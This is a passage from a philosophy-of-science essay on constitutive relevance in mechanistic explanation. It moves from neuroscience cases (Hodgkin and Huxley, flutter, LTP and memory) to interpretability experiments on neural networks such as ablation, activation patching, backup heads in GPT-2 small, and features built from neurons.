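In the first row, the early current reversed at a depolarisation of 105 mV in ordinary sea water and 78 mV in the diluted solution. The axon's resting voltage differed by 3 mV between the solutions, which brings the shift from 27 to 30 mV. If the lack of sodium had only weakened the membrane's response in general, we would expect a smaller current but would have no reason to expect it to reverse at these voltages.

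The evidence for potassium was weaker. Hodgkin and Huxley attributed the later outward current to potassium without a new experiment to identify the ion, relying on earlier findings that included radioactive tracer studies. This current also peaked 10 to 20 per cent lower in the choline solution, and the difference in resting voltage explained only part of the gap. They proposed two further effects that might account for the rest, but said they could not estimate the size of either, and they provisionally assumed that choline did not affect the potassium current directly. Because the proposed effects may not have been large enough, this explanation gives much less support than one that predicts a shift to within 2 mV.

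Aizawa calls an experiment *intralevel* if it changes and measures the same whole. Aizawa and Headley argue that Hodgkin and Huxley's experiments were of this kind, because they changed the axon's voltage and surroundings and measured the axon's current. This is debatable for the choline experiment, because taking the sodium out of the water prevents it from flowing into the axon, which is much like inhibiting a part. But Aizawa and Headley are right that nobody detected sodium entering the axon during a depolarisation, which MIE's activation experiment (CR2*) would require.

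### A current and what makes it up

The sodium hypothesis is about what the early current *consists of*, and causal betweenness does not fit this claim well. Let ψin be the step in voltage and ψout the total current that follows. The sodium flow is part of the total current at the same instant, so by Lewis's principle it cannot cause that total and is not causally between the step and the total.

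Craver and colleagues could choose a later output, such as the release of transmitter at the far end of the axon. In an unclamped axon, sodium entry helps cause that release, so it lies between the arriving signal and the output. Their account therefore gives a sensible result for sodium's role in signalling, but the voltage clamp tested a different claim more closely. It also matters little that the experiments fall short of MIE, because MIE is only a sufficient condition.

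Şerban argues from experiments on the action potential that results can meet all of MIE's formal requirements without requiring a constitutive interpretation. This is plausible for signalling, in which each step causes the next. But "sodium ions carry the early current" is not a claim about such a sequence, so Hodgkin and Huxley seem to have discovered more than causal mediation. The sodium flow did lie between the voltage step and the reading on their equipment, but they were studying the membrane and used the reading only as evidence about it.

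NDC, which counts the sodium current as a constituent of the total current, describes the relation between the two better. It is less convincing as an account of how Hodgkin and Huxley reasoned. They did not look for a cause that changed the total current without changing the sodium flow, and they could hardly have recognised one, because they had no separate measurement of the sodium flow. Aizawa and Headley point out that Baumgartner and Casini infer constitution to explain why a connection cannot be broken, whereas Hodgkin and Huxley inferred a flow of sodium to explain the current.

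Aizawa's account fits this reasoning best, which isn't surprising because he and Headley chose a case in which experimenters couldn't access the part. The two abductive accounts are also compatible, because NDC could be right about what makes sodium a constituent even if physiologists discovered that it was one in another way.

### Vibrating the skin and stimulating the cortex

Later neuroscientists could both record from parts of the brain and stimulate them. When something presses rapidly and regularly on the skin of the hand, we feel a sensation called *flutter*. In 1968, Talbot and colleagues vibrated the skin of monkeys and recorded from the primary somatosensory cortex, or S1, an area that receives signals from the skin. Its *quickly adapting* (QA) neurons respond mainly to changes in pressure, and some of these fired in time with the vibration.

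In 1998, Romo and colleagues replaced the vibration with *microstimulation*, small electrical currents delivered to area 3b of S1. The monkeys pressed one of two buttons to report which of two stimuli had the higher frequency. According to Aizawa, the stimulation induced an experience of flutter. My outline of both studies follows Aizawa's description.

The philosopher David Kaplan used these studies in 2012 to illustrate mutual manipulability. In MIE's terms, the recordings are an activation experiment and the microstimulation is an excitation experiment (CR1e). Romo and colleagues tried to make the two match by driving a cluster of neurons, "mostly of the QA type, hopefully", in the rhythm that a vibration produces. So experimenters care about matching, although the match here was imperfect because Talbot and colleagues had recorded from single cells. Neither study inhibited the neurons,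 so together they do not satisfy MIE.

Craver and colleagues would also have to say where the phenomenon begins and ends. Aizawa distinguishes the *experience* of flutter, which happens in the cortex, from the longer process of perceiving it and from the monkey's whole behaviour, which ends with a button press. If ψin is the vibration and ψout the button press, both the firing of QA cells and activity in the nerves of the arm lie between them, but few people would call the activity in the arm part of the experience. To exclude it, we would need to know where the experience itself starts and ends, and neither study shows this.

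The firing of QA cells might also cause the experience without being part of it. Perhaps S1 passes its rhythm on to another area, and activity there makes up the feeling of flutter. Both studies would still have had the same results. Together, they support only the claim that the firing mediates between the vibration and the monkey's response, so Şerban's description seems the safest.

Following NDC, an experimenter could next try to produce the experience of flutter without changing the firing of QA cells, perhaps by stimulating an area that receives signals from S1. If she succeeded, QA firing could not be the only constituent of the experience. If many such attempts failed, we would have some reason to think that the firing is part of it.

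For Aizawa, each study gives some support to the hypothesis that QA firing makes up the experience, because the hypothesis would explain the result. A rival explanation, such as the possibility of a second area, can defeat that support. His account explains why the evidence is incomplete, but it leaves open how much support remains when the rival hasn't been ruled out.

### Experiments that stay on one level

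Kaplan leaves out another experiment in the 1968 paper, in which Talbot and colleagues vibrated the skin of human volunteers and asked what they felt. This is an intralevel experiment, since it changes what happens to a person and measures what the person reports. Talbot and colleagues wrote that recording from single cells had so far revealed little about how the cortex produces sensations, and they set out to combine the two methods.

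Aizawa argues that MIE does not account for this combination. None of its conditions involves an intralevel experiment, and if the conditions are jointly sufficient, nothing else should be needed. It is therefore unclear why Talbot and colleagues also studied the volunteers.

He makes the same point about studies that Prychitko had used, which come closer to satisfying MIE. They concern MT, an area of the visual cortex. Monkeys watched dots, some moving together and the rest at random, and reported the direction of the shared movement by looking towards one of two targets.

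- *Inhibition.* Newsome and Paré (1988) trained two monkeys until they could tell up from down when only about 1.8 per cent of the dots moved together. They then injected a toxin into MT in three of the four hemispheres. The percentage that the monkeys needed rose by 400 to 800 per cent on the side opposite the injection but did not change on the same side.
- *Excitation.* Salzman and colleagues (1990) stimulated columns of MT cells in three monkeys. When the dots moved in a column's preferred direction, stimulating it made a correct answer more likely.
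- *Activation.* Britten and colleagues (1992) recorded from single MT cells during the task. The responses of single cells typically accounted well for how the monkeys' performance depended on the strength of the movement.

Aizawa points out that all three studies depended on training, in which the experimenters showed the dots and measured the monkeys' answers without touching MT.

The argument from sufficiency is weak, because one kind of evidence can be enough to establish a claim without preventing other kinds from counting as evidence for it. Craver and colleagues themselves say that scientists can use evidence that MIE does not mention, such as anatomy and timing. The training is also less of a problem than Aizawa suggests, because it established that the dots (ψin) regularly lead to the correct eye movement (ψout). MIE presupposes such a connection, and scientists measure both ψin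 and ψout in its activation experiment.

Aizawa considers a similar reply, that the scientists used only a conclusion from the intralevel experiments, not the experiments themselves. He answers that nothing in the historical record supports this distinction and that MIE has no place for the conclusion either. The second answer seems wrong about the MT studies, for the reason just given.

Hodgkin and Huxley's work is a better case for Aizawa, because its intralevel results supported a hypothesis about a *part*. He traces the difficulty to an assumption behind both MM and MIE, that we find out whether one thing depends on another by changing the second and measuring the first. Hodgkin and Huxley changed the voltage and measured the total current, then drew a conclusion about a flow of sodium they had not measured. Adding a fourth experiment to MIE would not capture this inference, which doesn't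 work by manipulating one thing and measuring what depends on it. Aizawa concludes only that scientists also use another method, not that MIE is false.

Reviewers of Aizawa's work have often replied that MIE was never meant to describe scientific practice, and that it may only give sufficient conditions or set a norm for scientists to aim at. Aizawa doubts this, because Craver said in 2007 that he wanted to describe the standards neuroscientists use. If MIE only gives sufficient conditions, Aizawa asks why anyone who studies science should care about it. If it is a norm, he says, we still have to look at practice to justify it, and where the two conflict, the mistake may be the philosopher's.

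A standard can be useful even if no experiment fully meets it. The ideal of a drug trial in which no patient drops out helps us judge how much dropouts weaken a real trial. Similarly, MIE can explain why recording from the neuron PVM is not enough to show that it is a component. But Craver and colleagues advise philosophers to learn about constitutive relevance from the interlevel experiments that scientists use. If scientists rarely use the full set, it is less clear why philosophers should base their account of constitution on that set rather than on the wider mixture of evidence.

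### Drugs, saturated synapses and memory

Şerban and Holm apply Baumgartner and Casini's argument to research on long-term potentiation (LTP) and memory, where scientists have done many interlevel experiments without reaching agreement. According to this argument, a common cause could explain the results of any pair of experiments, one in each direction, so only a long series of failed attempts to separate LTP from memory would support the claim that LTP is a component of memory.

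In one of their examples, heavy drinking impairs memory and also inhibits LTP. But alcohol affects membranes and synapses throughout the brain, so it might impair memory by some other route. To show that it does so by blocking LTP, scientists would have to vary the other routes and find that the correlation remains.

Drugs that block NMDA receptors are more selective, but they raise a similar problem. A 1995 study found that rats on such a drug can learn the pool task after practice, even if the practice isn't spatial. One interpretation is that the drug makes it harder for rats to move or cope with the task, and practice helps them overcome this.

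Other experimenters tried to *saturate* the synapses of the hippocampus, stimulating them so strongly that none could strengthen further. This should prevent new learning if learning requires LTP. In 1989, Castro and colleagues reported that rats could not learn a spatial task normally after this treatment, but could once the LTP had faded. In 1993, Jeffery and Morris found instead that the animals with more LTP learned the task better. Refined versions of the procedure did not resolve the disagreement.

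This history fits the view that evidence for constitution accumulates slowly, but most of these problems also arise in research on causes. Alcohol is a poor tool for studying LTP because it has many other effects, and it would be equally poor for testing whether LTP causes some later event. Baumgartner and Casini's argument concerns a different problem, which is that an intervention that changes a whole must also change some of its parts. That problem would remain even if a drug affected nothing but LTP. The difficulties with alcohol and saturation are therefore not good evidence that constitution in particular requires indirect inference.

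Şerban and Holm also seem to apply NDC too broadly. In studies of how rats learn to distinguish smells, the stimulation that served as a cue produced LTP in the hippocampus even in animals that did not learn. They take this as evidence that LTP and memory are decoupled. But NDC allows a cause to change constituents without changing the phenomenon, so a cause that changes LTP without changing memory is no evidence against constitution. An animal that learned while its LTP was blocked would be a problem for constitution, but would show only that LTP is not the whole set of constituents. Şerban and Holm recognise that such a result would not settle whether LTP is irrelevant.

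Neuroscientists accept causal models of how LTP comes about more readily than the constitutive claim that LTP is a component of memory. Şerban and Holm, who point out this difference, attribute it to the special difficulty of inferring constitution. Another explanation is that memory involves the whole animal, so experiments on it can go wrong in many more ways.

### Whether anything is left over

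In 2020, Şerban and Holm took no position on whether constitution and causation are different relations. In 2026, Şerban argues that under MIE they are not. MIE avoids the incoherence of MM by replacing a hierarchy of wholes and parts with a sequence of events in time. The experiments are then evidence of what mediates between an input and an output, and the word "constitutive" adds no theoretical content. She doesn't think this undermines mechanistic research, which she says explains well because scientists have sophisticated methods for investigating causes at many scales, not because they discover a second kind of relation.

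She considers three ways to defend a distinctive relation of constitution and argues that none works once we identify constitution with causal betweenness.

A defender might distinguish two types of constitution, the way marble makes up a statue and the way stages make up a process, and say that mechanists mean only the second. But if being a stage is just being causally between an input and an output, the distinction doesn't help, because the stages are then causal intermediates, and interlevel experiments provide no evidence about relations like that of the marble to the statue.

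Another defence is that constitutive explanations have a value of their own. Knowing how a touch makes a worm reverse is more satisfying than knowing only that it does, but we can already learn how from a list of the causes between the touch and the movement. To defend constitutive explanation as a special kind, we would need to identify something that such a list leaves out.

The remaining defence is based on levels. Neuroscientists say that ion channels are at a lower level than neurons, and neurons at a lower level than behaviour. A sequence of causes has no levels of its own, so perhaps the levels come from constitution. Kistler develops this into an objection to Craver and colleagues. If the worm's reversal is just a chain of neurons firing, and each firing is just a chain of ion movements, we can keep replacing each link with a finer chain until we have one long chain at the lowest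 level, if a lowest level exists. The neurons and the reversal are then only labels for parts of that chain.

Kistler rejects this conclusion because biologists stimulate and measure whole worms and whole neurons, not only their smallest parts. He proposes that experiments directly reveal only causal relations, but that these can connect things at different levels. Scientists build a causal model for each part, combine the models, and add a claim of constitution where a part lies inside the whole and its activity falls between the input and the output. Experiments therefore support claims of constitution indirectly. But his proposal relies on location to identify parts, so the bacteria inside an aphid would probably count as parts of the aphid again.

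Kistler's objection also seems too strong. If ALML's firing is identical to certain organised movements of ions, it is as real as they are. Discovering that heat in a gas is the motion of molecules did not show that gases are never hot. Similarly, Craver and colleagues can reply to Şerban that if constitution *is* causal betweenness, finding nothing more to it does not show that it doesn't exist.

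Still, a purely causal model of the membrane would leave out the fact that the total current is the sum of the separate currents. This is a problem for Şerban if she means that mechanistic explanations never need a non-causal relation, and for Craver and colleagues if they mean that betweenness covers every case of constitution.

### Disagreements about results and about a word

Restating these disputes without the word "constitution" is one way to separate them. Craver and colleagues and Şerban both accept that a touch causes ALML to fire and that the firing causes the worm to move. They expect the same result from every experiment on the worm. They disagree about whether to call the firing a constituent, and whether that word implies more than that the firing is a causal intermediate.

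The dispute over whether evidence is direct also depends largely on definitions. If constitution is betweenness, a good set of experiments tests the relation itself, though extending the result from the laboratory worms to others still takes induction. If constitution means that *no* cause can change the whole without changing its parts, a finite number of experiments cannot test it completely. Craver could therefore agree with Baumgartner and Casini about what each experiment shows and still disagree about whether it shows constitution directly. The choice of definition also affects which parts belong in an explanation. If ψ is a car's speed, for example, betweenness can include the engine, which lies between the accelerator and the motion, while NDC seems to leave it out.

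Aizawa's dispute with defenders of MIE is more clearly about evidence. They can agree on what it means for sodium to carry a current and still disagree about whether Hodgkin and Huxley had enough reason to believe that it did. Historians could help by finding out how often hypotheses that scientists accepted on such grounds held up once someone could detect the proposed part. The question about flutter is also partly about evidence. An experiment could show whether the feeling can occur without QA cells in S1 firing, but if the two always went together, we would still have to decide whether "the experience" includes that firing or begins just after it.

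## 2020 to 2026: Testing whether a network component lies between input and output

Researchers who study artificial neural networks can read every value a network computes, replace any of them, and run the same input again with everything else unchanged. They rarely have the problems of Hodgkin and Huxley, who could not measure the flow of sodium, or of Romo and colleagues, who could only hope that their electrode drove the right kind of neuron. Experiments on networks therefore show what the tests for causal betweenness can establish when researchers carry them out exactly.

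### Units, weights and heads

An artificial neural network is a program that computes an output from an input in many simple numerical steps. It consists of *units*, or neurons, each of which holds a number called its *activation*. To compute an activation, the program typically multiplies the activations of earlier units by numbers called *weights*, adds the results and applies a simple function to the sum. A *bias* unit has the same activation whatever the input. The units form *layers*, and one run through the layers from input to output is a *forward pass*. Training adjusts the weights, but they stay the same during a forward pass.

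Many language models are *transformers*. A transformer splits text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and stores a list of numbers for each position. Researchers call these lists the *residual stream*. Each layer contains several *attention heads*, which move information from earlier positions to later ones and add their results to the stream. Each layer also contains a block of ordinary units called an MLP. At the end, the model computes a score, or *logit*, for every token that might come next.

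In the notation used so far, ψ is the whole computation, ψin is its input, ψout is its output, and φ is the activation of a unit or a head.

### Mediation in a network

Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, credit Vig and colleagues with popularising causal experiments on networks in 2020. Vig and colleagues used Judea Pearl's methods for causal mediation to score neurons and attention heads by their *indirect effect*. Let m be some measure of the output, such as the logit of the correct token, and let z₁ be the component's normal activation on input x. The experimenter changes the activation to z₂ and runs the rest of the network again:

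indirect effect = m(x, with z = z₁) − m(x, with z set to z₂)

Interpretability researchers already describe their work as a search for mediators, which is what Şerban says MIE amounts to. In *Mechanistic?*, Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) find the same idea in the narrowest common use of "mechanistic interpretability", which means finding the causal mechanisms inside a network that turn its input into its output. Some researchers also require a complete pathway from input to output. For example, *induction heads* help a model continue "ABABA" with "B" by finding what followed "A" earlier. By the stricter standard, we would have to identify these heads and also explain how the model detects the repetition and how it gets from the heads to its prediction.

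Most of the experiments use two inputs. A *clean* input produces the behaviour, and a *corrupted* input is similar but lacks something the behaviour depends on. The experiments match MIE's conditions closely, although the detailed match below is an inference from how researchers define the experiments:

| Condition in MIE | On the worm | On a network |
|---|---|---|
| CR1i (inhibition) | touch the worm and silence ALML | run the clean input and *ablate* the component, or give it its value from the corrupted input (*noising*) |
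| CR1e (excitation) | stimulate ALML without a touch | run the corrupted input and give the component its value from the clean one (*denoising*) |
| CR2* (activation) | touch the worm and record from ALML | run both inputs and compare the component's activations |

Noising and denoising are the two forms of *activation patching*. Denoising meets MIE's matching condition better than any experiment on the worm, because the component receives exactly the value that the clean input produces. The background also stays fixed if the experimenter uses the same network and the same two inputs throughout, so the problem raised by Baumgartner and Casini's worm with three backgrounds does not arise. Matching can still fail if she sets a component to a large value she chose herself, as she would by driving ALML at 150 spikes per second.

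Mechanistic Validity's *The Neuroscience Lens*, a web page on standards of evidence in interpretability, explicitly applies Craver's constitutive relevance to networks. It compares ablation to a lesion and patching to stimulation. For the top-down half of mutual manipulability, it proposes training a network until it loses a behaviour and checking whether the component has changed. Mechanistic Validity's *Philosophy of Science* proposes changing the input instead of training the network.

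Changing the input is closer than retraining to what Craver meant by setting ψ. Retraining can change weights throughout a network, so it might affect the behaviour and the component by separate routes. Damage elsewhere in the network could also remove the behaviour but leave the component intact, just as a paralysed worm may still have a working ALML.

### A network with one input

A small network shows how the tests can disagree. Its input x is 0 or 1, and it computes:

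- h₁ = x, h₂ = x and h₄ = x
- h₃ = 1 (a bias unit)
- g = 1 if h₁ + h₂ + 2h₃ ≥ 3, and g = 0 otherwise
- y = g

The connection from h₄ to g has weight zero, so h₄ does not appear in the sum. The sum is 2 when x = 0 and 4 when x = 1, so the output y always equals x. The tests give these results:

| Unit | Does it change with x? | y when x = 1 and the unit is set to 0 | y when x = 0 and the unit is set to 1 |
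|---|---|---|---|
| g | yes | 0 | 1 |
| h₁ | yes | 1 | 1 |
| h₃ | no | 0 | 0 |
| h₄ | yes | 1 | 0 |

Without intervention, y would be 1 in the third column and 0 in the fourth. So g passes all three tests and is a constituent under MIE.

Ablating h₁ does not change y, because h₂ alone brings the sum to 3. Therefore h₁ fails CR1i, just as either kidney does in a person with two. But if an experimenter holds h₂ at 0, changing x from 0 to 1 still changes y from 0 to 1, so an active route runs through h₁. The excitation experiment reveals the same route, because h₂ is already 0 when x = 0.

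The bias unit h₃ resembles the bottom bracket of a bicycle, in that y depends on it but x never changes it. It cannot turn y on by itself, because that would take an activation of at least 1.5 and its activation is always 1. The activation of h₄ follows x perfectly but has no effect on y, much like the neuron PVM in the worm's escape. An experimenter who only recorded activations could not tell h₄ from h₁.

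### When ablation and patching disagree

Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, explain why noising and denoising can give different answers. Write y(a, b) for the output when the input is a and the component has the value it would take on input b. With 1 as the clean input and 0 as the corrupted one:

- noising effect = y(1, 1) − y(1, 0)
- denoising effect = y(0, 1) − y(0, 0)
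- interaction = noising effect − denoising effect

The interaction measures how much a component's effect depends on what the rest of the network is doing. For g, both effects are 1, so the interaction is 0. For h₁, the noising effect is 0 and the denoising effect is 1, so the interaction is −1. If g needed a sum of at least 4, h₁ and h₂ would both have to be on. The noising effect of h₁ would then be 1, its denoising effect 0 and the interaction +1.

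Such interactions are always possible in transformers, because the residual stream carries information past every component. When an experimenter patches one head, the information that bypasses it still comes from the other input. The interaction disappears if the later layers just add the two contributions. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that otherwise its size is at most the product of three quantities: how much changing the input alters the component, how much it alters what bypasses the component, and how sharply the later computation curves.

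This fits their measurements. They ranked the attention heads of GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, by each effect and compared the rankings, where a correlation of 1 means perfect agreement. The correlation was 0.996 on a grammar task whose two inputs differ in whether one word is singular or plural. On a task about names, it was 0.919 when they swapped the names and 0.509 when they replaced them with unrelated ones. In the larger GPT-2 medium, it was as low as 0.15. Two careful researchers could therefore pick out quite different heads in the same network on the same task.

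Ablation and patching can disagree more generally. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves that a component's success under patching and its importance under ablation depend on generally unrelated quantities. In some cases, patching any one of several components changes the result but ablating any one of them does not, as with h₁ and h₂. *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation* (2026) compared the two operations on circuits in a pretrained model, and the effect sizes differed by 0.224 to 0.852 across all five cases.

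For MIE, this means that inhibition and excitation measure different quantities. If we require both interventions to succeed, we exclude h₁ when either h₁ or h₂ is enough, and when both h₁ and h₂ are needed. If we require only one intervention to succeed, along with the recording, we find h₁ in both cases.

### Backup heads in GPT-2 small

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...", where the right answer is "Mary". They measured the *logit difference*, the score of the right name minus the score of the wrong one. It averaged 3.56 over 100,000 sentences, and the right name scored higher in 99.3 per cent of them.

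The model has 144 attention heads, in 12 layers of 12. Working backwards from the output, Wang and colleagues found a *circuit* of 26 heads, a part of the network responsible for the behaviour. In outline, the circuit has three stages. Some heads detect that "John" occurs twice. A second group passes this information to a third, the *name movers*, which makes them attend less to "John". The name movers then copy the remaining name to the end of the sentence.

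To find the name movers, Wang and colleagues replaced what a single head sends directly to the output with what it would send for a sentence containing three unrelated names. They left the other heads at their original values. The logit difference fell greatly when they did this to any one of three heads. But when they knocked out all three and let the rest of the network respond, it fell by only 5 per cent, because eight other heads, which they call *backup name movers*, took over the role.

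These two results are compatible, because the first experiment shows that the name movers affect the output when the other heads are held fixed, and the second shows that the other heads change when the name movers aren't working. This redundancy differs from that of h₁ and h₂, because h₂ does the same thing whether or not h₁ is working. Wang and colleagues suspect that the backups come from *dropout*, a training method that switches off parts of a network at random and so favours networks that still work when any one part is missing.

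In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) re-examined the same heads. On their sentences, removing the three name movers lowered the logit difference only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of the backups rose from 0.57 to 1.68. They then removed the name movers again but froze the backups at their outputs from the intact network. The logit difference fell by another 0.57, so the backups' increased activity helped to preserve the behaviour.

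Gong and colleagues also prove that a completely dormant backup can look exactly like an irrelevant part. The two can have the same activation in the intact network, the same effect on the output when a researcher nudges them slightly, and no effect when she ablates either one alone. They therefore ablate each head twice, once in the intact network and once after removing the name movers, and rank heads by how much the effect grows. For a randomly chosen pair of one backup and one other head, this method ranked the backup higher about 94 per cent of the time, compared with about 67 per cent for the best method that used only the intact network.

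### Is a backup a constituent?

It is less clear whether a completely dormant backup belongs to the mechanism. The freezing experiment shows that the backups lie between removing the name movers and the output, but the phenomenon we wanted to explain starts with an input sentence. Mechanistic Validity says that whether the backups belong to the circuit depends on whether we define it by how the network operates normally or under ablation.

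The active-route test doesn't decide this, because we choose the background. If we can choose a background in which the name movers are off, a dormant backup can be on an active route. If we allow only states that the intact network enters on its own, the backup fails the test, but we also rule out the experiment that held h₂ at 0 while x was 1.

Observing the network without intervening is a better way to separate the two cases. When x = 1, h₁ adds 1 to the sum that g receives, although the sum would have been high enough without it, whereas a dormant backup adds nothing. Craver and colleagues' appeal to a productive process would lead us to expect this difference, and in networks researchers can measure the contribution directly. By this standard, the backup heads as a group are constituents of the normal behaviour, because they contribute 0.57 to the logit difference even when the name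 movers are working. A completely dormant head would be a constituent only of the network's recovery from damage, which is a different phenomenon.

Compensation can also come from repeating the same layers. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) examined models that pass their activations through one set of layers several times. In one model, removing the information about a single concept during the second loop changed none of the correct answers, because later loops recomputed that information. Removing a wider range of information during the same loop affected the answers. An ablation that has no effect may therefore show only that the experimenter removed too little.

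Wang and colleagues used three criteria to check their circuit, and each tests something different:

- *Faithfulness.* With everything outside the circuit knocked out, the heads in it still achieved 87 per cent of the original logit difference.
- *Completeness.* The circuit should respond to damage as the whole network does. It passed when the experimenters removed heads at random or by type, but a deliberate search found sets of heads whose removal produced a gap of up to 3.09, or 87 per cent of the original logit difference.
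- *Minimality.* For every head in the circuit, there should be other heads whose removal makes that head matter. Each head then accounted for at least 1 per cent of the original logit difference.

A smaller circuit with no backup heads was about as faithful as the full one, so a circuit can be faithful without including every constituent. The minimality criterion is close to the active-route test because it resembles holding h₂ at 0 to reveal h₁'s contribution. The full circuit failed the completeness criterion, so its 26 heads are probably not the whole mechanism.

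The circuit also leaves out the MLPs. Knocking out any one MLP other than the first did little harm, but knocking out all the later ones made the model unable to do the task. So some of the later MLPs presumably also lie between the sentence and the answer.

### What should replace a component's activation?

An experimenter who ablates a component has to put some number in its place. *Zero ablation* uses zero, *mean ablation* uses the component's average over many inputs, and *resample ablation* uses its value on some other input. The choice matters even in the small network. Suppose that x is 0 half the time, so that h₁, h₂ and g each average 0.5. When x = 1, the output is normally 1, and the three methods change it as follows:

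| What the experimenter replaces | Zero | Mean | Value from x = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| g | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| h₁ and h₂ together | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| h₃ | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Mean ablation makes h₁ and h₂ seem irrelevant, even when both are ablated, because replacing each with its mean of one half is just enough to bring the sum to 3. Zero ablation makes the bias unit seem as important as g.

Wang and colleagues found that zero ablation gave noisy results, perhaps because later parts of the network rely on a component's average activation. They instead replaced activations with their averages over sentences with three unrelated names. This kept the information that a head was outputting a name, for example, but removed which name it was. According to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), different choices of method can yield different circuits from the same model and task.

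In *FlyHack* (2026), the choice of replacement value led to opposite conclusions. The researchers took models of vision whose connections follow a map of real neural wiring and looked for small sets of connections that would reproduce a model's response to at least six of eight clips of moving stripes. When they set all other connections to zero, a step-by-step search found no such set of up to 60 connections in any of ten models. When they replaced the other connections with averages from the same clip, the search succeeded in 16 of 20 cases, with a median of 4.5 connections.

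But only three of those small sets contained a path from a light-sensitive cell to the part of the model where the researchers read off the direction of movement. The other sets did not connect input to output, so they could not have been the mechanism. They still reproduced the behaviour because information about the clip had leaked into the output through the averages. On the betweenness view, researchers therefore also need to check that the input's effect passes through a faithful set of parts.

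To test whether φ lies between ψin and ψout, it seems best to replace φ with its value on a suitable corrupted input, because this changes φ only in ways that a change of input would. Zero ablation tests more broadly for anything the output depends on, so it also finds standing conditions.

### Weights as standing conditions

A network's input doesn't change its weights during a forward pass, so no active route can run through a weight, although changing a weight can change the output. By the standard that seemed best for the bottom bracket, weights are standing conditions of the computation, not constituents of it.

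In *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, Rabiza comes close to this view. He applies a well-known account of mechanisms to image-recognition networks and lists initialising the model's parameters, which include its weights, among the *setup conditions* of a run. But he also counts connections, along with neurons and circuits, as entities in a network, and he does not discuss whether a weight is constitutively relevant in Craver's sense.

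Both descriptions can be right if we distinguish a weight from what passes through the connection. In the small network, the connection from h₁ to g has a fixed weight of 1. Through it, g receives the weight multiplied by h₁, which changes with x. Setting the weight to zero has the same effect on g as setting that product to zero, so we cannot use experiments of this kind to determine which of the two is the constituent. A researcher who says that a connection belongs to a circuit can mean that the product lies between the input and the output.

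Attention weights can be confused with the weights set by training. An attention weight is how much a head takes from a given position in the text. The model uses its trained weights to calculate attention weights afresh for every sentence, so attention weights, unlike trained weights, are activities that can lie between input and output.

Whether a component is a constituent also depends on the phenomenon. If ψ is *learning* to complete sentences, ψin might be the training text and ψout the improved predictions. Training changes the weights, and those changes alter the predictions, so they are constituents of learning. Neuroscientists similarly study long-term potentiation as a possible component of the mechanism for storing memories, but a synapse's strength may stay nearly constant while a mouse uses a memory to find a platform.

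### Why almost every unit lies on a path

In the small network, h₄ is not on any path to the output because its only outgoing weight is exactly zero. This rarely happens in an ordinary trained network. Most units receive input from the previous layer and pass output on, and every attention head adds to the residual stream. Mueller and colleagues say that we can treat all of a model's components as mediators between its input and output.

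For a given pair of inputs, requiring an active route excludes any unit that has the same activation on both. But logits can take almost any value, so if a unit's activation changes at all, some logit will usually change too, perhaps by a tiny amount. If any difference counts, nearly everything that responds to the sentence is a constituent of completing it.

A complete description of a network would be accurate but not much use as an explanation. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) accepts the complete record of a network's computation on an input as a valid causal-mechanistic explanation, but not a good one, because it is so complex. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) likewise calls a complete mathematical description of a model useless for explaining its behaviour in specific contexts.

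Researchers therefore include a component only if its effect is large enough. One possible threshold could be 1 per cent, which every head in Wang and colleagues' circuit reaches, but the idea of betweenness gives no reason to prefer 1 per cent to 0.1 or 5. Researchers can use the theory of mediation to work out how much of an effect passes through a component, but not to decide how much is large enough to include the component.

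Comparing a circuit with randomly chosen parts helps to rule out the possibility that damaging any similar number of parts would have the same effect. *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* (2026) reports such a comparison for networks that process images. Adding noise to parts of a proposed circuit changed the output substantially more than adding the same noise to the same number of parts outside it. This is good evidence that the method picked out more important parts, but it does not show that the other parts contribute nothing.

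Mechanistic Validity also includes *specificity* as a criterion, to separate parts that carry out a task from bottlenecks that many tasks share. The suggested test uses two circuits and two tasks. Ablating each circuit should impair its own task but not the other. The page compares a bottleneck to a factory's power line, which is needed for production but isn't part of any particular manufacturing process.

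The comparison with a power line works for a bias unit, because neither responds to the input. It works less well for the page's example, a position in the residual stream at the first layer, which carries information about the sentence towards the output. A part can also belong to several mechanisms. The worm's muscles contract both when it flees a touch and when it searches for food, and this doesn't exclude them from either mechanism. It is useful to know whether a part is specific to one behaviour, but constitutive relevance doesn't require specificity.

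Even with a good threshold, the list of components may be poor. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) points out that neurons, weights and attention heads often don't correspond neatly to functional roles. A single head can contribute to several unrelated tasks, and one step of a computation can be spread across many heads. Experiments on units defined by programmers may therefore show accurately what lies between input and output without dividing the computation into meaningful parts.

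## 2021 to 2026: Features and the neurons that make them up

Because single neurons and attention heads often have no clear role, many interpretability researchers look for *features* instead. A feature is a property that a network represents, such as whether the subject of a sentence is plural. Researchers often model a feature as a direction in a layer's activation space, so its value is a weighted sum of many neurons' activations. One neuron can then contribute to many features.

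A neuron in one layer can cause a neuron in the next to become active, because the two are earlier and later stages of a computation. But once the neurons in a layer have their values, a feature of that layer has its value too, without further computation. By Lewis's principle, the neurons cannot cause the feature, and they are therefore not causally between the input and the feature. So, as with the total current across a membrane, the non-causal accounts of constitution apply here, but betweenness does not.

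### A feature made of two neurons

Suppose that a layer has two neurons with activations φ₁ and φ₂, and that the direction d = (0.6, 0.8) represents a feature. If ψ is the feature's value, then:

ψ = 0.6φ₁ + 0.8φ₂

On some input the neurons have the values n = (1, 0.5), so ψ = 0.6 + 0.4 = 1.0. To remove the feature, a researcher usually subtracts its value times its direction:

(1, 0.5) − 1.0 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.4, −0.3)

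The feature's value is now 0, and both neurons have changed. The second neuron's activation is −0.3. Many networks use neurons whose output is never negative, so no input could produce this state in them. GPT-2's neurons can have slightly negative outputs, but none below about −0.17.

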